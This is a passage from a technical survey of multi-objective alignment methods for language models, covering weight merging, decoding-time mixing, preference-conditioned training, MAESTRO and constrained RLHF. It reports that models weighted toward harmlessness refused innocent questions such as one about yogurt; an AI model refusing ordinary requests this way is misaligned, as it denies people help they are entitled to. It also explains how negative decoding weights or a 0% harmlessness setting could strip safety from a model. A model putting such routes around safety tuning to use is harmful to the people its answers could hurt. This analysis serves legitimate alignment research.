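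| Task, preferences beyond the ends | FP2 without further training | New network, 1,000 steps | FP2 after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (×10⁶) | 5.40 | 5.17 | 5.65 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.47 | 5.15 | 5.54 |
| Hopper, two objectives (×10⁷) | 1.90 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.93 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.41 | 2.46 | 2.91 |
| Hopper, three objectives (×10¹⁰) | 2.42 | 1.92 | 2.55 |

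On Walker2d and Swimmer, FP2 performed worse than even the briefly trained new network. Yet its alignment score, which measures how well the policy's returns match the requested trade-off, was 0.94 out of 1 on Walker2d. The score depends on the direction of the returns, not their size, so a walker can balance speed and energy roughly as requested while doing badly at both. Fine-tuning helped on every task, but it requires trajectories from the missing region, and an organization with only old records may have no safe way to collect them.

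## Combining separately trained language models: rewarded soups

The simplest way to give users of a language model a choice of trade-offs is another weight sweep, called multi-objective RLHF in this setting. Its objective, as given by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Preference Orchestrator*, replaces the single reward in the usual RLHF objective with a weighted sum of the reward models' scores, w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M, and keeps the penalty for drifting from the reference model, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

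Every new preference vector requires another training run and produces another model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured the training time for LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Eleven weightings of harmlessness against helpfulness took 102 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or about nine hours each. At that rate, the 66 runs of a three-objective sweep would take over 600 hours. These times are already low because Lee and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed.

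### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one model per reward, all from the same starting model. To serve a preference vector, they average the models' parameters in those proportions:

θ = w₁θ₁ + … + w_M θ_M

If two models are averaged with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a parameter that is 0.20 in the first and 0.10 in the second becomes 0.17. Merging requires no further training, and the merged model is no larger than either original. If users can judge answers but can't state weights, developers can try several mixtures and keep the one that scores best on sample prompts.

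A shared starting point helps weight averaging work by keeping the models close together. For nearby models, Rame and colleagues show that the averaged network's output is approximately the average of the individual networks' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between their weights. Because networks are nonlinear, averaging two that were trained from different random starts usually produces a bad network. Similarly, blending PGMORL's walking policies worked within a family of policies but not across families.

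The method assumes linear mode connectivity, which means that on every reward, the merged model scores at least as high as the weighted average of its components' scores. This requirement is modest, because a developer could get the same average by sending each request to one of the components at random. Rame and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that the merged models trace the whole Pareto front. The true front is unknown, so they test this assumption by comparing the merged models with directly trained ones.

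The main language-model test of rewarded soups used LLaMA-7B to summarize texts, with one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Each score is the area between a method's front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and direct training 0.340. On Reddit posts, merging did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. For image captions, with two measures of word overlap as the rewards, both methods scored 0.140. Merging the models from two training runs thus worked about as well as a sweep of direct training runs, and it still worked when the training runs were twice as long.

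The other language-model tests provide less evidence about conflicting objectives. For technical questions, movie reviews and general assistance, the reward models all score whether an answer is adequate and differ mainly in how their developers built them. The only directly trained model used for comparison weighted the rewards equally.

Merging did worse where the rewards conflicted more. In captioning, training on a measure called METEOR lowered the other scores, and direct training gave a better front than merging for the pair of rewards that included METEOR. For a simulated humanoid, one policy was trained for speed alone and another with a penalty on large movements. A policy trained directly with half the penalty slightly beat mixtures of the two. Rame and colleagues expect merging to work less well when rewards are fully opposed, because training then moves the models further apart.

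### Why an average can miss the best compromise

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Training on each reward separately gives the models (1, 1) and (3, −1). For a user with equal weights, rewarded soups returns their midpoint, (2, 0), which has a weighted score of −3.5. The best model for this user is (2, −0.6), which scores −2.6.

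The second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first, so the best value of y is closer to the second model's. The rewards are equally sensitive to x, so the best value of x is midway between the two models' values. No single mixing proportion gives the best values of both x and y. The best mixture gives the second model 71% of the weight and scores −2.86. Searching for a better proportion therefore recovers most, but not all, of the loss.

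Rame and colleagues derive a general bound for quadratic rewards of this kind. Suppose each model scores Δ lower than the other on the reward the other was trained for. If the two rewards' sensitivities to each parameter differ by at most a factor of two, the best mixture of the models falls short of the highest achievable equally weighted reward by at most 2.8% of Δ. With a factor of ten, the limit is 17%. The quadratic approximation is reasonable for real reward functions when the models stay close together.

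### The geometric mean of the optimal models

Developers can also combine the models' output probabilities, which has a firmer theoretical basis. Take one prompt, and let π(y) be the probability of answer y. For a reward r, define a new distribution

p(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting it into the training objective gives

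average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals p. The optimal model is therefore p, the reference model reweighted by the exponentiated reward.

Now suppose that p₁ to p_M are the optimal models for M rewards, with the same reference model and the same β. Raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

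p₁^w₁ · … · p_M^w_M = constant · π_ref · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M) / β )

The reference model appears only once because the weights sum to one. The right side has the same form as before, with the weighted reward in place of r. After rescaling, the weighted geometric mean of the separate optima is exactly the optimal model for multi-objective RLHF.

To see how this differs from choosing a model at random, suppose the reference model gives equal probability to three answers, β is 1, and the rewards are for helpfulness and harmlessness.

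| Answer | Rewards | Helpful model | Harmless model | Random choice of model | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | (2, 0) | 57% | 8% | 33% | 27% |
| Careful | (1.5, 1.5) | 35% | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| Refusal | (0, 2) | 8% | 57% | 33% | 27% |

The geometric mean favors the careful answer, which both models find acceptable, over answers that only one of them likes.

The models must be trained with the same β. If the first used β = 0.1 and the second β = 0.2, equal exponents would give the first reward twice the weight of the second. Each model must also be close to optimal. If every answer's log-probability is within L of its ideal value, the identity above implies that the combined model falls at most 2βL short of the optimum. But L applies to whole answers, so an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 2 over 200 tokens.

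### From whole answers to single tokens

Nobody can list every possible answer and rescale its probability, so Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply the formula one token at a time. Their method, Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD), runs every component model on the text so far, raises each model's next-token probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies the results across models, and picks the token with the highest product. This is equivalent to averaging the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, with the same weights.

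The token-by-token version is only approximate because it doesn't account for how the components differ later in the answer. Suppose both components start an answer with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. After "Yes", one component gives ending A a 90% probability and ending B 10%, and the other does the reverse. After "No", both give two endings equal probability. With equal weights, the geometric mean over whole answers gives each "Yes" answer a score of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 and each "No" answer 0.25. After rescaling, the total probability of "Yes" is 37.5%. A token-by-token rule gives it 50%, because both components give "Yes" that probability as the first word.

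Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce performance. Because MOD picks the top token each time, it also does not sample from the optimal distribution. They justify this choice by a slightly different goal, that of finding the answer most likely under the reference model among those whose weighted reward is high enough. Even then, MOD meets the goal exactly only if it searches over whole answers.

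Rewarded soups averages the models' parameters, which is closely related to averaging their logits. If two models differ only in their final linear layer, the two methods give identical results. For models whose parameters are close, averaging parameters approximates averaging logits, but there is no guarantee in general. For example, reversing the sign of both the query and key matrices in a language model's attention layers leaves the output unchanged, because the signs cancel. Averaging this copy with the original sets both matrices to zero. Two models can therefore behave identically and still merge badly, although ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to flip the signs in this way.

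Shi and colleagues tested MOD on LLaMA-2-7B with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With equal weights on all three, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. This percentage is hard to interpret because comparison data determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, not their zero point. MOD also had a better Pareto front than parameter averaging for each pair of rewards, but its front for harmlessness and humor was worse than that of multi-objective RLHF.

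Because MOD combines only the models' outputs, the models can differ in size as long as they split text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. With weights of (0.75, 0.1, 0.15), the combination scored 45.1 on coding and 44 on math problems, compared with 41.7 and 33 for the coding model alone. But with nearly equal weights, it scored only 22.0 on coding, lower than any of the three models alone. The models had different starting points, so the exact derivation doesn't apply to them.

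The weights can be negative, as long as they sum to one. Shi and colleagues combined a model tuned for better answers with one tuned for safer answers, and lowered the second weight from 0 to −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, while helpfulness stayed between 7.3 and 8.7. Parameter averaging with the same weights produced a single word repeated over and over. Anyone who can read the token probabilities of both models could therefore use the safety-tuned model to make the other more harmful.

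### Bone Soups: components trained on mixed rewards

Xie and colleagues keep parameter averaging but change what the components learn. With two objectives, each component trains on a mixture that gives its main reward a share b and the other reward 1 − b. Since the components no longer represent pure objectives, the user's weights are no longer the right merging coefficients. Bone Soups finds the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ for which the mixtures add up to the user's preferences:

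b λ₁ + (1 − b) λ₂ = w₁

(1 − b) λ₁ + b λ₂ = w₂

With b = 0.7, a user who wants (0.6, 0.4) gets coefficients of (0.75, 0.25). For (1, 0), the coefficients are (1.75, −0.75), so the method has to extrapolate beyond its components.

In the two-parameter example, Xie and colleagues train the components on 60%–40% mixtures of the two rewards. The components are (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45), and their midpoint is almost exactly the best model for equal weights. But the error is larger than with rewarded soups when a user cares about only one reward. For the first reward alone, extrapolation gives about (1, 0.06), which scores −0.87, while rewarded soups returns its own first component, which scores 0.

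In practice, the ends of the front can improve too. On a question-answering task, the component trained on mixed rewards was more factual than one trained on factuality alone. Training on the single reward was less stable and stopped early when the model drifted too far from its reference model. Part of the gain may therefore come from better-trained components rather than better placement along the front.

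Xie and colleagues choose b from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training each option for 20% of the usual steps. This short test favored 0.6 on all three pairs of question-answering rewards. They report that 0.6 was also best after full training for two pairs, but their table of hypervolumes shows this for only one. The differences were small, and eight other mixtures with arbitrarily chosen shares all beat rewarded soups. When Xie and colleagues used the user's weights directly with the new components, instead of the corrected coefficients, the results on one pair were worse than those of ordinary rewarded soups.

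The table compares hypervolumes from two studies that used LLaMA-2-7B. Values are comparable only within a row.

| Study and objectives | Rewarded soups | MOD | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: helpful, harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Xie and colleagues: helpful, humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Xie and colleagues: two summary rewards | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Lee and colleagues: harmless, helpful | 8.79 | not tested | 9.48 |
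| Lee and colleagues: humorous, helpful | 5.54 | not tested | 6.98 |
| Lee and colleagues: two summary rewards | 0.92 | not tested | 1.47 |

In Xie and colleagues' tests, MOD is about level with rewarded soups, so its earlier advantage may not be general. Xie and colleagues' figures for Bone Soups include an extra step that moves the merged model further from its starting point, which they report improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues left this step out because the published code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. Without it, Bone Soups still beat rewarded soups on all three pairs, by more than the spread over five seeds. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the weighted score for the worst-served user preference was 0.41 with Bone Soups and 0.29 with rewarded soups.

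The relative lead is largest on summaries, where Lee and colleagues found that the two rewards are nearly independent. When objectives barely conflict, a model can improve on both at once, but a component model trained on only one reward is not optimized to do so.

### Training, memory and cost per token

Lee and colleagues also measured training time for harmlessness and helpfulness. MOD, which they did not run, can use the same components as rewarded soups and so needs the same training. In the table, M is the number of objectives and N is the number of preference vectors.

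| Approach | Training runs | GPU hours (M = 2, N = 11) | Models to store | Model passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | N | 102 | N | 1 |
| Rewarded soups | M | 18.5 | M | 1 |
| MOD | M | about 18.5 | M | M |
| Bone Soups | M, plus the search for b | at least 18.8 | M | 1 |

Searching for b by trying three values, each with 20% of the usual training, can add the equivalent of 60% of a full training run, though some of that work may be reusable. Lee and colleagues avoided the search by fixing b at 0.7, but they report that results are sensitive to this choice. In the same comparison, a single model given the weights in its prompt took 9 hours to train.

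A model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. A merged soup needs no more than that and runs at the speed of a single model. MOD with three full models needs 42 gigabytes and three times the computation per token. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory because the components can share one base model, but each component still has to process every token. The components can run in parallel on separate machines, so the user's wait need not triple.

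When many people use the system at once, however, a provider needs a separate merged copy or adapter for each trade-off they want, because a merged model fits only one preference vector. MOD can serve every trade-off from the same M models by changing only the weights used to combine their predictions.

Adding an objective later takes the least training with rewarded soups and MOD, which need only one more component. Bone Soups trains every component on a mixture of all the rewards, so a new objective requires retraining them all.

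## One language model steered by stated weights: from Panacea to MAESTRO

Rewarded soups and MOD need a separately trained model for each objective, and they combine these models by formula to produce compromises without further training. The alternative is a single language model that takes the trade-off as an input, like the preference-conditioned policies for robots. Developers have supplied this input through the prompt, as target scores or weights, and through the model's parameters.

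### Target scores in the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. (Rui Yang is not the Yang of Envelope Q-learning.) The method scores every answer in a dataset with each reward model, rescales the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and writes them into the prompt after the question. The model learns to predict the answer from the question and the scores. Users then write the scores they want into the prompt. The offline robot methods use the same technique, return conditioning.

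Few answers in ordinary data score well on several rewards at once, so a second stage generates better ones. The model answers 20,000 training prompts, each with the target score set to the maximum on every reward except one, which gets a random target. Yang and colleagues discard answers that fall below the 70th percentile on every reward, then fine-tune the model on the rest.

A user with a preference vector still has to convert it into scores. In the main version, the user requests the highest score in the data for any objective whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of objectives, and proportionally less for the others. With two objectives, weights of (0.7, 0.3) mean requesting the maximum on the first and 60% of the range on the second. Equal weights mean requesting the maximum on both, which probably matches no answer in the data, like the mining company's request for (10,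 10). The main version still worked better than the literal conversion, where equal weights mean requesting half the range on each objective. A third version, where they mean requesting about 71% on each, did about as well as the main one.

SteerLM, which Yi Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, also writes scores into the prompt. According to Yang and colleagues, it uses a limited set of levels for each quality, such as 0 to 10, and does not aim for the Pareto front.

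Yang and colleagues report that Rewards-in-Context, with two rounds of generated answers, took 153 GPU hours, against 623 for rewarded soups and 1,477 for five directly trained models. Lee and colleagues later measured 20.1 hours for Rewards-in-Context, slightly more than for rewarded soups. Both teams used LLaMA-2-7B, but one reinforcement learning run took about 300 hours in the first study and about nine in the second. The saving depends mostly on how much compute the reinforcement learning takes.

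### Weights in the parameters

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, apply Pareto set learning to language models. A hypernetwork that generates a whole language model is out of the question, and even a small low-rank adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has nearly 20 million parameters. Panacea therefore learns one adapter and lets the preference vector rescale parts of it. Each weight matrix of the model becomes

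W = W₀ + Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ + s · Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼqⱼᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix, which stays fixed. The first sum contains eight simple learned matrices that are the same for everyone. The second contains one for each objective, multiplied by that objective's weight wⱼ and a learned scale s. The multipliers σᵢ and s·wⱼ act as the adapter's singular values, the strengths of its separate components. The scale is necessary because the learned σᵢ are usually between 0.00001 and 0.01, so a raw weight of 0.5 would be far too large next to them. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned scales with a fixed one, every value they tried gave a much worse front.

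The formula is linear in the weights, so Panacea mixes parameters as rewarded soups does. But rewarded soups trains each component separately, while Panacea trains them all together. At each step, Panacea draws a random preference vector, inserts it into the matrices, and trains on the objectives combined with those weights.

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front with linear or Tchebycheff scalarization, under assumptions that they call easy to satisfy. But one of these assumptions, that the network can reach the best possible score for every preference vector, covers most of what a developer would want to find out. Panacea's network may well fall short, because it can respond to each weight through only one simple component per matrix.

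Panacea reached a hypervolume of 840, against 519 for rewarded soups, when training LLaMA-2-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness with RLHF. The lead was much smaller (0.337 against 0.318) with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparison data without a separate reward model. Zhong and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on up to ten styles, including humorous, formal and sycophantic. With all ten, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12 against 0.01 for rewarded soups, which they describe as an order-of-magnitude improvement. But hypervolume multiplies across objectives, so a twelvefold lead over ten styles corresponds to about 28% on each. The lead with three styles (0.50 against 0.29) corresponds to about 20% on each.

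Lee and colleagues reimplemented Panacea and tried several learning rates, but its hypervolume was below that of rewarded soups on all three pairs of objectives they tested. Their study and the original Panacea study both tested helpfulness and harmlessness with LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful requests, but got opposite results. Neither study shows conclusively which method is better.

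Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Kaiwen Wang and colleagues published in 2024, also steers the model through its parameters. It keeps several copies of part of the model and mixes them in proportions that depend on the preference vector. Training again uses sampled preference vectors. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) mixes parameters in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other.

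### Weights in words

A language model already follows written instructions, so the simplest way to give it the weights is to state them in a sentence. MO-ODPO, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds such a sentence to the prompt and trains the model with DPO. The model writes two answers, reward models score both, and the answer with the higher weighted sum of scores counts as better.

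Suppose one answer scores (0.9, 0.2) for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other (0.4, 0.8). With weights of (0.6, 0.4), the first wins by 0.62 to 0.56. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.60 to 0.55. The model can learn from such a pair that the weights matter. If one answer is better on both counts, it wins under any weights, so the model can't learn about the trade-off from that pair. As Lee and colleagues point out, the method therefore depends on a starting model whose answers already make different trade-offs.

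Lee and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with LLaMA-2-7B and got nearly the same returns for every preference vector, even after four passes through the data. Gupta and colleagues had reported a well-spread front with a larger model, longer training and updates to all the parameters, so Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to their setting rather than to the method.

### Which preferences to train on

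Panacea, CLP and MO-ODPO all draw training preferences from a distribution that somebody fixes in advance. Panacea's stated goal is to maximize

average over w drawn from p of w · V(π_w)

where π_w is the model's behavior under the preference vector w, V is its return vector and p is the fixed distribution. This is expected utility. If one network could be perfect for every w, the choice of p would not matter, as long as p covered all preferences. A real network has limited capacity and training time, so it gives up some preferences for others.

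For example, suppose a model scores 1.0 for 90% of preferences and 0.4 for a difficult 10%. Raising the first score to 1.1 and lowering the second to 0.3 increases the average from 0.94 to 1.02. Training on the average will make this change, even though it hurts the users the model already serves worst.

The usual choice for p is a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that sum to one. It has one positive parameter per objective, written α. With two objectives, (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely, larger equal values concentrate them around an even split, and smaller equal values make it more likely that one objective gets nearly all the weight. One objective gets more than 90% of the weight in about 41% of draws under (0.5, 0.5), 20% under (1, 1), and 0.2% under (5, 5).

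Lee and colleagues trained models under all three. For harmlessness against helpfulness, the center-heavy (5, 5) gave the best front. For humor against helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst of the three and the front collapsed, while (0.5, 0.5) restored it. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to regions of preferences that are hard for one pair of objectives but not for another, though they do not explain what makes them hard. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that the best setting differed between benchmarks, at 1.0 on one and 0.7 on another.

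One possible reason is how strongly the rewards conflict. In their measurements, harmlessness and helpfulness rewards rank two answers the same way in only 26% of cases, compared with 36% to 38% for humor and helpfulness. When two rewards conflict strongly, moderate changes in the weights may change which answer is best, so a model can learn the trade-off from preferences near the center. A weaker conflict may require more extreme weights.

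Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024), in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, replace the random draws with a schedule. Each step uses several evenly spaced preference vectors, which are close to the center early in training and closer to the extremes later. They argue that networks should learn general features before specialized ones, and that random draws can neglect one task for several steps or jump from one extreme to the other. Their main tests were on image networks. The schedule is also fixed in advance, so it cannot adapt to preferences that turn out to be difficult.

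### MAESTRO: an adversary chooses the preferences

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. Each prompt opens with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective and an instruction to put higher weights first. The model then trains to maximize the weighted reward while an adversary, a second optimizer with the opposite goal, shifts the Dirichlet parameters toward preferences with low scores:

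maximize over the model, minimize over α: average over w drawn from Dirichlet(α) of w · V(π_w)

Without the Dirichlet restriction, the adversary would always choose the single worst preference vector. Training would then focus on that vector alone and switch abruptly whenever another became the worst. A Dirichlet distribution spreads training over a group of nearby preference vectors.

Both parameters start at 1. In every round, the program first draws eight prompts with a random preference vector for each, and the model answers them. For each objective i, the adversary computes

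gᵢ = average of (R − b) · (log wᵢ − expected log wᵢ)

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ)

Here R is an answer's score, b is the average score in the batch, and η is a step size of 0.1, or 0.3 with three objectives. The second factor is positive when a draw gave objective i more weight than usual. If such draws scored below average, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ grows, so the next draws favor that objective more. αᵢ can never become negative because the update multiplies it. Lee and colleagues also keep it between 0.001 and 100.

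Suppose there are two draws, one with weights (0.8, 0.2) that scores 0.2 below the average and one with weights (0.2, 0.8) that scores 0.2 above it. With α = (1, 1), the expected logarithm of each weight is −1. The formula gives g₁ = −0.139 and g₂ = 0.139, and α becomes (1.014, 0.986). The average weight on the first objective rises from 0.5 to about 0.507. Each step is small, but many steps in the same direction can move the distribution a long way.

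The model then answers 64 new prompts, with preferences drawn from the updated distribution, and trains on its answers with PPO. It has a separate critic output for each objective and sums the weighted advantages, as in the advantage-level option for humanoid robots.

### Why the adversary needs rescaled scores

If the adversary used the raw weighted rewards, it could choose weights that don't reflect how well the model does, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Suppose all reasonable answers score between 2 and 4 on harmlessness and between −2 and 0 on helpfulness. The weighted score is then lowest when all the weight is on helpfulness, so the adversary would shift weight there even if the model's answers were very helpful.

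Lee and colleagues therefore compare each answer with the other seven in the batch, one objective at a time:

rescaled reward = average over the other answers of σ(τ · (its reward − their reward))

The function σ turns a difference into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and τ controls its sharpness. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the result. With a very large τ, the result is the share of other answers that score lower, so the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. The paper uses τ = 1, where scale still has some effect. For example, in a batch with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the middle answer gets 0.43, but it would get 0.50 if all the rewards were ten times as large.

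Rescaling the rewards by their known minimum and maximum produced similar fronts, so the main benefit of the comparison is that it doesn't require knowing the range beforehand. The rescaling applies only to the adversary. The model still trains on the raw weighted rewards, so a reward with a wide range can dominate its behavior. The meaning of "80% harmless" therefore depends on the units of the two reward models.

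The eight answers also respond to different questions, so a difficult question can be mistaken for a difficult preference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the update is a heuristic, not an unbiased gradient of the goal stated above. Their theorem about that goal establishes that a model close to the best possible score for every preference vector is also close to optimal for the worst case, but not that the algorithm finds such a model.

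A more basic problem is that a low score doesn't always mean the agent is serving a preference poorly. In the mining example, a perfect agent scores 10 when only one mineral counts and 5 at equal weights, so an adversary would concentrate on equal weights even though the agent can't improve there. Comparing each score with the best attainable one would solve this, but finding the best attainable scores requires training a model for each preference vector. Lee and colleagues observe that MAESTRO's scores are much higher at the ends than near the center, and that the adversary favors the center. They do not show how α moved during training, so it is unclear why this adversary did well on humor against helpfulness when a fixed center-heavy distribution failed there.

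### Results on three datasets

All the methods started from LLaMA-2-7B and trained low-rank adapters. The assistant tasks use questions from BeaverTails and from HH-RLHF, a collection of ordinary and harmful requests. The third task is to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives averages over five training seeds, with eleven preference vectors per pair of objectives. "Worst score" is the lowest weighted reward for any preference vector. Higher scores are better throughout.

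| Objectives and measure | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups | Rewards-in-Context | Panacea | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, harmless and helpful: hypervolume | 8.79 | 9.48 | 6.60 | 7.72 | 10.59 |
| Expected utility | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Worst score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| BeaverTails, humorous and helpful: hypervolume | 5.54 | 6.98 | 4.55 | 4.46 | 8.87 |
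| Expected utility | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.51 |
| Worst score | 0.35 | 0.67 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| Reddit, summary quality and faithfulness: hypervolume | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.32 | 0.79 | 1.48 |
| Expected utility | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Worst score | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.62 | −0.28 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO leads on every measure by more than the spread between seeds. On summaries, it matches Bone Soups on hypervolume but ranks third on expected utility and fourth on the worst score. The two summary rewards barely conflict, so there is little trade-off for the adversary to work on. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave almost identical answers whatever the preference vector.

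Lee and colleagues provide plots but no numbers for HH-RLHF and for all three assistant objectives together. They report that MAESTRO's fronts match or exceed those of models trained separately for each preference vector. They call MAESTRO comparable to Bone Soups on the trade-off between humor and helpfulness. This must refer to HH-RLHF, since the gap on BeaverTails is large. With three objectives, MAESTRO covered a wider region than both kinds of soup and Rewards-in-Context.

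Training took 8.95 hours on one A100 graphics processor, about as long as each of the eleven separately trained models took. Every other method in the table took more than twice as long, including Panacea at 20.4 hours.

Surprisingly, one model can match eleven models that were each trained for a single preference vector. Zhong and colleagues saw the same result with Panacea and suggest that learning about one objective helps with the others. It may also be that the separate models were not close to their own optima after such short training.

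When harmlessness is traded off against helpfulness, much of MAESTRO's lead over other methods must come from using PPO on a model with the weights in its prompt. The adversary is probably not the main reason, since Lee and colleagues describe the gain over fixed distributions as modest. It matters more for humor against helpfulness, where the gain over every fixed distribution was substantial.

### Other judges and other objectives

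A model can learn to score well on its reward models without becoming more helpful or less harmful. To check for this, Lee and colleagues re-scored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while the front of Rewards-in-Context collapsed. Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models, which may make it especially dependent on them.

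Evaluation with the new judges also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward that all the methods had used. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalized them. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because refusing is usually the correct response to its prompts, but for the same reason it reveals little about unnecessary refusals.

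In another test, they took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it to balance humor and helpfulness instead. They also ran the reverse. The trained models' answers covered four to five times the range of the untrained starting model's answers to the same prompts. They conclude that the models had learned to act on stated preferences in general. Answer length may explain part of the result. The helpfulness reward favors thorough answers, the humor reward favors brief ones, and refusals are short. A model that just wrote less as the weight on helpfulness fell would do fairly well on both pairs.

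The evidence is narrow in other ways. LLaMA-2-7B dates from 2023, answers were limited to 128 tokens, and the models that scored harmlessness and helpfulness during training were versions of GPT-2 large, which has under a billion parameters. No people judged the answers, and no test had more than three objectives. Eight samples can easily steer a three-parameter Dirichlet distribution, but ten objectives would probably need many more samples.

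MAESTRO also relies on linear weights and average rewards, so its answers can jump between extremes where the front is flat, and its objective doesn't penalize a mix of reckless answers and refusals whose average reward is high.

### Who may set the weights?

A weight on humor mostly affects the person who asked for it, but a weight on harmlessness can affect people who have no say in the conversation. One of Lee and colleagues' example prompts asks for 80% harmlessness and then asks how to make a bomb. Anyone who can edit that prompt can also ask for 0%, and at that setting the training reward does not include harmlessness.

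Zhong and colleagues argue for user control because children need an extremely safe assistant, while chemists know the hazards of their work and care more about useful answers. A model that treats everyone the same suits neither group, and it can neglect people whose views are rare in the training data. Even a model without adjustable weights learns a trade-off, because each person who marks the better of two answers decides, without stating it, how much safety should count against usefulness. Explicit weights at least make that choice visible. The refusals about yogurt show that a high fixed weight on harmlessness also has drawbacks.

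But the chemist example works only if the system knows who is asking. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores, a risk they see in every method that trains a model to follow such inputs, and they recommend extra checks and filters. A provider could also set the weights itself, or let a school set them for its pupils. This is easier to enforce when the weights go into the parameters, as in Panacea, because users of a hosted model cannot access those. When the weights are part of the prompt, the provider also has to stop users from typing their own preference sentence.

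Many users may not want to choose the weights themselves. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu and colleagues argue that people struggle to do so, for example when they ask for advice on a sensitive political topic. They train a small network to predict weights from each prompt. Its training targets come from scoring the answers that people preferred and applying a softmax to the scores, which turns (2, 1) into about (0.73, 0.27). This method assumes that a high score for a quality means that the quality mattered. The weights also depend on each reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 3 to every score from the first reward model would change the weights in this example to about (0.98, 0.02).

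If a provider let users choose any weight on harmlessness above a set minimum, that minimum would not guarantee a minimum level of safety, because enough helpfulness can outweigh any amount of harm in a weighted sum. Suppose a dangerous, detailed answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −1 and 1.5. At equal weights, the dangerous answer wins by 0.5 to 0.25. Raising the minimum weight on harmlessness to 0.6 makes the refusal win by 0.5 to 0, but an equally harmful answer that scores 5 for helpfulness would still beat the refusal by 0.8 to 0.5. Ruling out such answers requires a limit on the harm itself, as in constrained training.

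## Limits instead of weights: Safe RLHF and constrained training

Constrained training maximizes one objective while keeping the others within stated limits. A limit is often easier to state than a weight. A carmaker can say in advance how many hard stops per hour it will accept, but it has to train a policy to find out what a weight of 0.7 on comfort does. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that no simple relation links a weight to the returns of the policy it produces, so tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

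### Turning a limit into a price

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. One reward is there to be maximized, and each of the other quantities, called costs, has a limit. With a single cost, the problem is

maximize V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ b

where V_R and V_C are the policy's expected total reward and cost, and b is the limit. (A floor under a second reward works the same way with the signs reversed.) The solution is normally Pareto optimal, because any policy with more reward and no more cost would also meet the limit and would be a better solution. The exception is a tie, in which another policy earns the same reward at a lower cost.

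Most algorithms replace the limit with a price on the cost. They maximize the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ (V_C(π) − b)

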